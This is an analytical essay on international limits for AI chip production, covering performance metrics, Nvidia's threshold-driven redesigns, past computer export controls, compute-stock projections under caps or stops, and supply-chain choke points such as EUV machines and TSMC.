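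TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it uses, so a chip can run faster with shorter numbers and have the same TPP. From Ironwood to the TPU 8t, peak speed rose 2.7-fold, from 4,614 to 12,600 trillion operations per second. TPP rose only 37%, from about 36,900 to 50,400, because Ironwood reaches its peak with 8-bit numbers and the 8t with 4-bit numbers. Whether 37% understates the improvement depends on how well models work with 4-bit numbers, and Gupta and Mugazambi report that large models stay accurate with them. If so, a developer who switched from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could do four times as many operations on a chip with the same TPP. Drafters could set a separate speed limit for each number length, but they would have to add another whenever engineers found a new format.

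Makers also rate the same chip differently for different work. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* lists Nvidia's R200 at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training. Tom's Hardware later gave 50,000 trillion for running finished models. The chip's TPP would be 140,000 or 200,000, depending on which figure the law accepted.

**Manufacturing process.** A legal limit can't be based on the names of manufacturing processes either. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC makes the TPU 8t and 8i with its 3-nanometre process, while heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reported that at least their computing silicon uses 2-nanometre technology. These nanometre figures are commercial labels and no longer correspond to the size of any part of a transistor. A process limit would need to use physical measurements,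 such as the number of transistors per square millimetre.

TPP and density don't capture improvements in energy efficiency. XPU.pub estimates from the power consumption of a full pod that an Ironwood chip draws about one kilowatt, which works out at 4.6 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. An H100 drawing its rated 700 watts performs about 2.8 trillion. Electricity often limits the size of a data centre, and a fixed power supply could support about 60% more work with Ironwood. But energy use is harder to write into law than peak speed because it varies with the task, the clock speed and the cooling.

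### Chips redesigned to stay under the threshold

Nvidia has already adapted to such rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's first controls on AI chips, issued in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s.

Nvidia then made the A800 for the Chinese market, with the A100's full arithmetic speed but links of 400 GB/s. It made the H800 the same way, by cutting the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s. Customers could still train large models on either chip, though less efficiently when thousands of chips had to exchange results.

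A year later the Bureau concluded that chips outside its limits could provide "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the condition on links and introduced the density test. The new thresholds of 4,800 for TPP and 5.92 for density are just below the A100's values of 4,992 and about 6.0, so the rule covered the chip regardless of the speed of its links.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under the lower tier's limits, with a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 and a density of 2.9 against 3.2. It had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but faster memory and the full 900 GB/s links. By the same calculation as above, it could read a 70 GB model 57 times a second, compared with 48 for the H100. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running finished models. In April 2025 the US government extended its licence requirement to the H20 and to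 any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or links.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Above the October 2022 limits? | Above the October 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
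| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

In each redesign, Nvidia reduced only what the rule measured and kept as much of the rest as it could. It did this for a single market while developing faster chips for everyone else. Under a worldwide limit, Nvidia, Google and their competitors would have no faster chips to sell, and would probably put far more engineering effort into improving whatever the limit didn't measure.

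### Why limits on exported computers kept rising

The United States has used performance limits since the Cold War to restrict exports of powerful computers, which can help to design weapons and break codes. In the 1990s it measured computers by "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the national-security limit was 260 MTOPS until 1998, and then 2,000.

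Ordinary computers soon passed that level. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop exceeded the limit for exports to some countries, and Apple advertised it as a personal computer that the government classified as a weapon. For countries such as China and Russia, the licence threshold rose to 85,000 MTOPS in 2001 and to 190,000 in 2002, 95 times the 1998 figure.

A second difficulty was that buyers could join many cheap processors into a cluster. By 2006, some Chinese clusters built from widely available parts were among the 500 fastest computers in the world. The Bureau considered these machines when it set its next limit, because denying China computing power it could assemble itself would mainly hurt American exporters.

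It also replaced the formula, composite theoretical performance, which was hard to calculate and did not separate ordinary clusters from vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. The old formula also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which even cheap processors did well by then. This could make a machine look up to twice as capable at scientific work as it was.

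The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only 64-bit arithmetic. It multiplies a computer's peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others, and gives the result in "weighted teraflops". The new limit of 0.75 allowed about 0.83 trillion FLOP/s for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for a cluster of non-vector processors. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls, adopted both the formula and the limit. Officials had considered counting processors, or including memory and link bandwidth, but decided that these alternatives were hard to define or would require too much confidential data from makers.

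The 2006 formula would be close to useless for AI chips. It is based on 64-bit arithmetic, and TPUs do their matrix arithmetic with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so they would score near zero. Officials had good reason to leave out shorter numbers in 2006, but in 2022 their successors built the controls on AI chips around them. A measure fixed for decades will keep working only if engineers don't find a way of computing that it doesn't cover.

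Changing a measure can also take years. People had been proposing alternatives to the old formula since 1999. Two US departments assessed the options in 2004, Wassenaar members agreed on a replacement in December 2005, and the president had to give Congress 60 days' notice before the rule could take effect in April 2006. TPU scores, meanwhile, rose sixteenfold in the less than three years between the announcements of the v5e and the 8t. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* includes another round of changes to Wassenaar's limit.

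Regulators can also leave old thresholds in place by accident. A special review procedure for some exports had a threshold of 500 MTOPS, which the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted it had "repeatedly overlooked" when it raised the main limit. Another control still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985.

A worldwide limit on AI chips would avoid some of the pressure that pushed these limits up, because exporters could not complain about losing sales to foreign rivals who obeyed the same limit. But clusters would still be a problem, and so would ordinary computers. If processors for laptops and game consoles kept improving, they would eventually pass a limit set for 2023's AI chips, and governments would have to restrict them too or raise the limit.

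### Drafting choices

If negotiators wanted the TPU v5p to be the best legal accelerator, they could ban any chip that exceeds even one of three limits: a TPP of 7,344, memory bandwidth of 2,765 GB/s or link bandwidth of 1,200 GB/s. This would ban the H100, every TPU after the v5p, and the H20, which has memory bandwidth above the limit. Makers could no longer keep a chip legal by lowering its performance on one measure while raising it on another.

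Such a clause would have to define its units carefully. Google Cloud also gives the v5p's memory bandwidth as 2,575 gibibytes per second, and a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte. The chip's links carry 1,200 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. Google Cloud's *Enabling next-generation AI workloads* gives their speed as 4,800 gigabits per second, which is 600 gigabytes per second in each direction. These figures agree, but a chip maker could exploit a treaty that didn't specify the unit or whether to count both directions.

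Drafters would also have to define a chip. Ironwood consists of two pieces of silicon, or chiplets, each with its own TensorCore and half the memory, and software treats them as separate devices. If the limit applied to each chiplet, makers could put many small ones in a single package. Applying it to the package is safer, because the connection between chiplets is much faster than the links between packages (on Ironwood, six times as fast as one link). Makers might then place more packages side by side on a board, but the limit on links would make this less useful.

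A law could forbid both designing and making better chips, or only making them. A ban on design would need to specify whether a computer simulation or a university paper breaks it. US controls exempt published information and fundamental research, and a ban with the same exemptions would still allow much of the work on better chips. A ban on manufacture can refer to the order a fab receives. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells fabs to treat certain orders for Chinese companies as a warning sign if the product will contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The fab must then presume that it needs a licence, unless it can establish that the product falls outside the controls. A production limit could apply the same presumption to every customer. The transistor threshold would need to be lower to cover small chips, but the fab could apply the rule without working out what the chip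 was for.

A fixed limit gives companies certainty and offers less opportunity for lobbying, but it can quickly develop gaps, as the redesigned Nvidia chips show. The US government revised its own rule after only a year, partly because companies had found several ways to calculate the same score. As a compromise, the treaty could fix its purpose but put the numbers in an annex, where a technical committee could tighten them quickly but any increase would need the members' consent. Chip makers given advance notice of a production limit could stockpile equipment before it took effect. The Bureau rejected a six-month delay for its 2022 controls on the grounds that Chinese buyers would have done this.

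Consumer graphics cards need separate treatment because they use similar technology to data-centre chips. The US rule exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, as long as the TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. The Bureau lets exporters send some of the faster consumer chips to China without a full licence if they notify it first and it does not object within 25 days.

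Marketing is a weak criterion for a production limit, because a data centre can use a card however it is marketed. Three RTX 4090s match an H100's TPP, although they have less memory in total and much slower connections. Exempting cards with small memories and slow links would be more reliable, because those restrictions barely affect gamers but greatly hinder AI developers. A very low threshold would cover too many products. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists a minor US control that begins at 8 trillion operations per second, a speed that many phones now exceed. In 2023 the Bureau described such chips as low-level items and added them to an exemption for consumer devices.

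## Estimating how much a limit would slow AI

Four numbers are enough for a rough estimate of how a limit would change the world's AI hardware. Let C be the combined computing power of all working AI chips, d the share of it that owners retire in a year, N the number of new chips that factories make in that year, and p the average performance of a new chip. The total a year later is:

next year's C = (1 − d) × C + N × p

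A generation limit stops p from rising. A production cap on total computing power holds N × p steady, and a production stop reduces it to zero. None of these measures changes (1 − d) × C, the chips people already have.

### Starting figures

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100 (*AI Chip Sales*). A TPU7x, for example, counts as about 2.3. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Only 12 to 16 million were running, because buyers need a few months to install them.

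The five main AI chip makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold pace continued through 2026, makers would ship about 33 million H100-equivalents that year, including 11 million in the last quarter, and the world's stock would be about 53 million at the end of the year.

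This is an extrapolation, but later figures fit it well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, close to the 2.65-fold increase from 20 million to 53 million. *Largest AI Data Center* puts the running stock at 20.2 million on 31 March 2026, about what buyers had acquired by the end of 2025.

The growth then has to be divided between the number of chips, N, and the performance per chip, p. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts growth in p at about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If sales, measured in computing power, grow 2.5-fold a year, N must be growing about 1.56-fold.

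The rate at which chips are retired is the hardest number to estimate. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, and notes that people disagree about how long AI hardware lasts. A reasonable guess is 10% a year, because most of the present stock is less than two years old. That rate would be too low for an older stock of chips that last five years.

### Five years under each option

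Suppose a limit takes effect at the start of 2027. Without it, makers would ship about 83 million H100-equivalents that year, and shipments would grow 2.5-fold each year after that. Under a generation limit at the level of today's average new chip, makers would ship about 60 million in the first year, and shipments would grow 1.56-fold a year because factories could still make more chips. A cap at the late-2026 rate would allow 45 million every year. In the cap's first year, retirements would reduce the existing stock of 53 million to 47.7 million, and new production would bring the total to 92.7 million.

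The table gives the stock at the end of each year, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Option | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 53 | 131 | 325 | 811 | 2,027 | 5,067 |
| Generation limit at today's average chip | 53 | 108 | 191 | 317 | 514 | 818 |
| Production cap at today's rate | 53 | 93 | 128 | 161 | 190 | 216 |
| Generation limit at TPU v5p | 53 | 59 | 70 | 90 | 123 | 177 |
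| Production stop | 53 | 48 | 43 | 39 | 35 | 31 |

Freezing p alone would still let the stock grow 15-fold. At the end of 2031, after five years of the limit, the world would have about as much computing power as it would otherwise have had at the end of 2029, a delay of two years. The cap would increase the delay to about three and a half years by then. It would also eventually stop growth at 450 million H100-equivalents, because owners would then be retiring 10% of the stock, or 45 million, each year, which is as many as factories add.

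A limit at the TPU v5p is much stricter than one at today's level. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip. If that is typical of new chips, the v5p, which equals 0.46 H100s, has less than a fifth of their performance. The table assumes that factories would make as many v5p-class chips as they would otherwise have made of today's chips. They might make more, since one Nvidia R200 uses as much high-bandwidth memory as three v5p chips. With three times as many chips, the 2031 total would be about 470 million. But the first year would probably fall short of the table, because makers would have to restart an old product. Google received only about 160,000 v5p chips in the third quarter of 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

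The result for a generation limit depends heavily on how growth is split between N and p. The 1.6-fold figure holds for the leading supercomputers, but Pilz and colleagues give only 1.38-fold for AI chips in general. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed 1.35-fold growth from better chips and 1.65-fold from greater production. If better chips contribute a factor of only 1.35 to the current 2.5-fold annual growth, factories must be increasing their output by 85% a year, and the stock under the looser generation limit would reach about 1,500 million in 2031 instead of 818 million.

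The retirement rate matters mainly under a production stop. Doubling it to 20% would reduce the 2031 stock by 44%, to 17 million, under a stop, but by 6% if there were no limit.

The figures for growth without a limit are probably too high. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to nearly double every year for computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold annually. By 2031 it would reach about $26 trillion a year, a quarter of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI greatly sped up the economy.

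If companies instead kept spending at the late-2026 rate, the stock would still reach about 450 million by 2031, because each dollar would buy more computing power. A generation limit would remove most of that gain. The same money would buy roughly the same number of equally good chips each year, much as under the cap, and the stock would reach a little over 200 million. The limit would then halve the world's computing power rather than cutting it by five-sixths, as in the table.

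A shortage of electricity could also slow growth under a generation limit. Current chips draw around 1,000 watts each, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, 818 million H100-equivalents would need roughly 650 gigawatts, compared with a few tens of gigawatts for all AI data centres in late 2025. Companies normally get around 40% more computation per watt each year from new chips, and a limit would prevent most of that improvement.

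### How many chips the leading developers could get

A developer's progress depends on the chips it can obtain, and the leading developers use only part of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. If xAI and the main AI groups at Google and Meta are included, the share is probably still less than half. The rest serve cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

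If production stopped, the leaders could outbid these other users. A company that raised its share of a constant stock from 10% to 40% would have four times as many chips, which is about one year of growth at OpenAI's pace in 2024 and 2025. Such transfers already happen. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

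Chips that buyers have received but not yet installed would also reduce the effect of a stop in its first months. If installation takes three months, about 42 million H100-equivalents are running at the end of 2026 and another 11 million are waiting to be installed. Installing them would increase the running stock by about a quarter after the last factory had closed.

A limit would therefore slow the leading developers later than the world as a whole, and other users of AI chips would face the shortage first.

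### Better software

The formula counts only peak arithmetic speed, but developers also find ways to do more with each operation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines algorithmic progress as reaching the same capabilities with less computation, through better algorithms, data and training methods.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly software improved. It found that the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain each year and a 180-fold gain over five years. If software kept improving at that rate during a production stop, the 31 million H100-equivalents left in 2031 could do what would take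 more than 5 billion today, about a hundred times the present stock.

Prices have fallen even faster. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the price of running AI falls 98% a year for the same amount of text, while the price of the underlying computation falls about 30%. Prices are a poor measure of algorithmic progress because they also reflect competition and the use of smaller models, but they suggest that the number of chips is a poor guide to how much AI people can use. A November 2026 comparison by Epoch AI similarly found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

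Limiting chips might also slow improvements in AI software, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. A method that works on a small model often fails on a large one, and researchers often can't tell whether it will without training the large one. Some improvements are also worth little without a lot of computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attributed less than a hundredfold gain to many individual improvements combined. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.

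Participants in online discussions of Plan A have put the share of algorithmic progress that depends on computing power at anything from about half to about 90%. The difference matters a great deal for a production stop. Suppose the dependent share ended as soon as the stock of chips stopped growing:

| Share of software progress that depends on more chips | Software gain in five years | Useful computing power in 2031, compared with 2026 |
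|---|---|---|
| None | 180-fold | about 107 times |
| Half | 13-fold | about 8 times |
| 90% | 1.7-fold | about the same |

At 90%, better software would only just make up for the chips that wore out. That is the best case for a stop, however, because with a constant stock of chips, researchers could keep running as many experiments as they do now, and would probably turn to methods that save computation once they could no longer buy more. The true effect probably lies between the extremes, which are far apart.

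Some people also expect a new learning method that would need far less hardware than current models do. They point out that the human brain learns with little energy, and that researchers published most of the important ideas in AI freely, including the transformer. If such a method appeared, tens of thousands of groups might already have enough chips to use it, and a limit on new chips would come too late. Others think such a method is unlikely because so many past improvements helped only at large scale. Data about existing methods can't settle this disagreement.

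### What happens when a limit ends

Critics of pauses often warn of an overhang, in which progress held back by a limit accumulates and arrives all at once when the limit ends. The world would then have less time to adapt than if AI had advanced steadily.

If a limit covered only hardware, new chip designs would accumulate unused, along with money that companies had been unable to spend and any methods that work only with more computing power than the limit allowed. Better software would not accumulate in the same way, because developers could use most of it immediately on the chips they had.

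If designers kept improving chips on paper at the usual 1.6-fold a year during a five-year production stop, their latest design at the end would be about ten times as fast as today's. Factories that had stayed intact could in principle make as many chips as they do now, adding about 470 million H100-equivalents in a year to a stock of about 31 million. Total computing power would rise 16-fold in that year, compared with 2.5-fold a year recently. This is an upper estimate, because nobody could have tested the designs in silicon and many engineers would have left for other work.

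Even after such a jump, the world would have about 500 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2032, a level it would otherwise have passed in 2029. The limit would therefore still have caused a delay, but the sudden increase in computing power when it ended would be a shock.

Supporters of limits reply that governments can lift them in steps. If governments allowed 20 million H100-equivalents in the first year after a stop, for example, the stock would grow by only about half. Plan A similarly relies on a ceiling on AI capabilities that rises gradually over about a decade. This is a good answer, but only if the agreement is still working when the limit ends, because no one could set the steps if it had collapsed.

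A production cap carries less risk of a sudden jump than a halt in production, because the existing stock of chips would be larger and new chips would add proportionally less to it. Forethought objects that Plan A would create the opposite kind of overhang, because it holds back software while chips accumulate. Developers could start using forbidden software within days, but factories would need months or years to make many new chips, so holding back hardware leaves more time to react.

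### Whether the existing chips are already enough

All these figures describe how quickly the stock of AI chips would grow. If the world already has enough chips for dangerous AI, slowing that growth would offer little protection.

The existing stock of AI chips is large compared with what past training runs needed. At 40% of its peak speed, the largest data centre of November 2026 would take about half an hour to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a company with 1 million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. OpenAI, whose best model in 2023 was GPT-4, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

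Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need. If it took ten times the present stock with today's software, the world would reach it in 2029 without a limit, in early 2031 under the looser generation limit, and in 2034 under a limit at the TPU v5p. The cap or the stop would prevent it. If it took only twice the present stock, every option except the stop would allow it within five years, and all of those except the v5p limit would allow it by the end of 2028.

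Better software would bring all these dates forward, and AI may now be speeding up its development. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

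A few days later, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast depends on much the same kind of finding as METR's.

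Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up at its own laboratory even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model did better than the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment. In late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains there, The News International reported.

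If computing power still drives progress, as Google DeepMind's October report suggests, a chip limit would slow the leading laboratories once they had used up the chips they could take from others. If AI research assistants are the main cause of progress, a limit would probably slow it less, because the assistants can keep working on existing chips.

Those assistants also use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at normal prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This use cannot keep growing that fast for long on a fixed stock of chips, so a production stop would eventually force developers to trade off computing power between research assistants, experiments and paying customers.

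If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, limits on chips would have very little time to make a difference. At the end of 2027, the looser generation limit would leave the world with 82% of the computing power it would otherwise have, the cap would leave 71%, and a production stop would leave 37%. Even the stop would leave almost as many chips as there are now. On this forecast, rules on how people use existing chips should take priority over limits on new ones. A limit on production has a better chance of helping if dangerous systems are still several years away, as they may be if the speed-up at Anthropic fades or does not spread.

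### Phones, gaming cards and scattered data centres

The formula also leaves out chips that are not AI accelerators. If accelerators became scarce, developers might try to train models on ordinary phones and computers. Plan A estimates that one training run for a leading model would require linking together about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

Getting them to work together would be extremely hard. During training, machines that share a model must repeatedly combine their adjustments to its weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full set of adjustments, stored as 16-bit numbers, is 140 GB. An H100 can send that to a neighbouring chip in about a third of a second, while a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about three hours. Most phones also have far too little memory to hold the model.

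Engineers can reduce the traffic between machines by letting each one work alone for longer and by compressing what it sends. Even so, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run as of mid-2026 was only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. That run used AI chips in different places, so it doesn't show that phones would work too.

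A limit could narrow this gap. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so decentralised projects now have to grow that fast to avoid falling further behind. If a limit stopped the leaders' training computation from growing, decentralised projects that kept growing fivefold a year would close a thousandfold gap in a little over four years. They would still need to find the chips, and gaming cards are a more plausible source than phones because their arithmetic and memory are much faster.

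At present growth rates, the total computing power of consumer devices would not double until the mid-2030s. Plan A suggests that governments watch for that point. They could then require makers to redesign consumer chips to be useless for AI training, or cap the number of chips produced and let makers trade permits.

Linking professional data centres is much more practical than linking homes, because their owners can lay fast cables between them. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training over several sites as they run out of electricity at each one. They projected that the leading supercomputer of 2030 would otherwise need 9 gigawatts at one site, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

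Connecting data centres lets a developer use more chips for one model without adding to the world's total. The largest data centre of November 2026 holds only about 3% of the estimated world stock. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, mostly as companies put up new buildings full of new chips. A production stop would end that growth, but a developer who could connect ten existing sites of the same size would gain as much as from two more years of growth.

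## Where production can be stopped: the supply chain

An accelerator needs every step of its supply chain, so governments can stop production at any step that nobody else can take over. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this technically feasible today because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers exist. They leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. The choice of step determines how soon accelerator output falls, how long the stop lasts and how many phones and laptops the world loses as well.

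### Design and design software

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design most of the world's AI accelerators. Nvidia is by far the largest. By the end of 2025, its chips used more than three-quarters of all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Google's TPUs provided a little over a fifth of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2026, assuming total sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

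Chip engineers depend on software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, an American business with a German owner. Vendors usually license it per engineer, as Gwern notes, so they could cut off a chip designer by refusing to renew. This would delay the next generation of chips but would not reduce accelerator output, because fabs could keep making finished designs indefinitely.

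New designers can also appear quickly. Google had its first TPU running in its data centres 15 months after starting the project. Writing new design software from scratch might take a decade, but designers already have copies of the current versions. Control over design is therefore better suited to enforcing a generation limit than to stopping production.

### EUV machines and other fab equipment

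The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Each one is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to If Anyone Builds It. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. The Dutch, German and American governments could therefore each block new machines on their own.

ASML is struggling to keep up with demand. Its sales for the third quarter of 2026 were €11.7 billion (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Both increases together would let it build 69% more in 2028 than in 2026, but the company still expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects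 demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Customers already want to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

A ban on new machines would prevent a lot of future growth in chip production but do little at first, because existing machines would keep printing chips. TSMC's immediate problem is a shortage of cleanroom space, which it has to build before it can install any equipment, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). The ban would probably first limit output at fabs due to open around 2028.

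ASML could act much faster by withdrawing its engineers and spare parts. EUV machines need constant maintenance, and without it many would probably fail within months. The withdrawal would also stop production of advanced chips for phones and laptops, and affect memory production, since SK Hynix and its competitors use EUV machines. Epoch AI notes that customers have reportedly offered to pay for the machines SK Hynix needs to expand.

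Fabs can make fairly good accelerators without EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues say that substitutes for EUV might produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, which has about two-thirds of the TPU v5p's total processing performance, with older deep-ultraviolet machines that print fine patterns in several passes. Removing all EUV machines would therefore work like a strict generation limit, and governments that wanted to stop production completely would have to control the older machines too.

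Fabs need hundreds of other tools to deposit, etch and inspect layers. The main suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Several hold near-monopolies on particular steps, so the United States or Japan could also block new fabs by withholding these tools. As with EUV, machines already installed would keep working. Nearly every kind of chip depends on these tools.

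Fabs would run out of consumable materials sooner. Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that EUV machines expose, and it has a shelf life of only months. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. Korean fabs kept running by using stockpiles, other suppliers and imports that Japan still licensed, so the episode does not show what a complete cut-off would do.

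### Wafer fabrication

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older processes, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). Intel, the only other non-Chinese company close to the leading edge, mostly makes its own chips.

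If TSMC stopped making accelerator wafers, shipments of finished accelerators would continue for about four months. Epoch AI estimates that a fab finishes the processor about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. At the rate estimated for late 2026, 11 million H100-equivalents a quarter, about 13.5 million would still ship. Stopping packaging would halve that number. If governments also let TSMC finish the wafers it had begun, output would continue for several more months, because a leading-edge wafer spends around three months in the fab.

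Samsung and Intel could take over some of TSMC's work. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, shared with TSMC, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Each manufacturing process has its own design rules, so a designer that switches manufacturers has to adapt its chip, which takes a year or more if the chip is large. An order that covered only TSMC might therefore be effective for one or two years, at least against the largest customers. A completely new manufacturer would need far longer. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex.

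**AI's share of wafers.** The damage to other products depends on how many leading-edge wafers go into accelerators. In 2025 the four American designers used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, or roughly 400,000 of 3.2 to 3.5 million, according to Epoch AI. That share has since risen steeply, as the main accelerator designers moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, including the CPUs and networking chips for AI servers.

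Their figures allow a rough estimate of AI's share of all leading-edge wafers. Phones account for about 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Phones and ordinary CPUs together make up about 40% of 3-nanometre wafers, so the 3-nanometre total must be at least 1.1 million, with some 640,000 for AI. If accelerators on the older 5-nanometre family still use 400,000, AI takes about one million of perhaps 3.5 to 4 million leading-edge wafers, or between a quarter and a third.

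Governments could stop AI chip production without closing leading-edge fabs by telling TSMC to refuse accelerator orders and letting it use the freed capacity for phone and laptop chips. This supports the claim in *If Anyone Builds It* that ending AI chip production need not have much effect on consumer hardware. Closing every leading-edge fab, by contrast, would have stopped production of about seven wafers of other chips for each accelerator wafer in 2025, and would stop two or three in 2026.

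A cap on AI chips would noticeably reduce TSMC's revenue, however. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 68% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones made up only 21%. Orders from phone makers could not quickly replace that much business.

A freeze on EUV machines would affect phone buyers before AI companies, because TSMC already gives AI customers priority over consumer electronics. If leading-edge output stayed at four million wafers a year, AI chip production could still grow fourfold by taking all of them. Chiam and colleagues calculate that, with no new EUV machines, moving a quarter of phone makers' 3-nanometre wafers to Google in 2026 would yield about 1.5 million more TPU7x chips, equivalent to about 3.5 million H100s, if there were enough memory and packaging.

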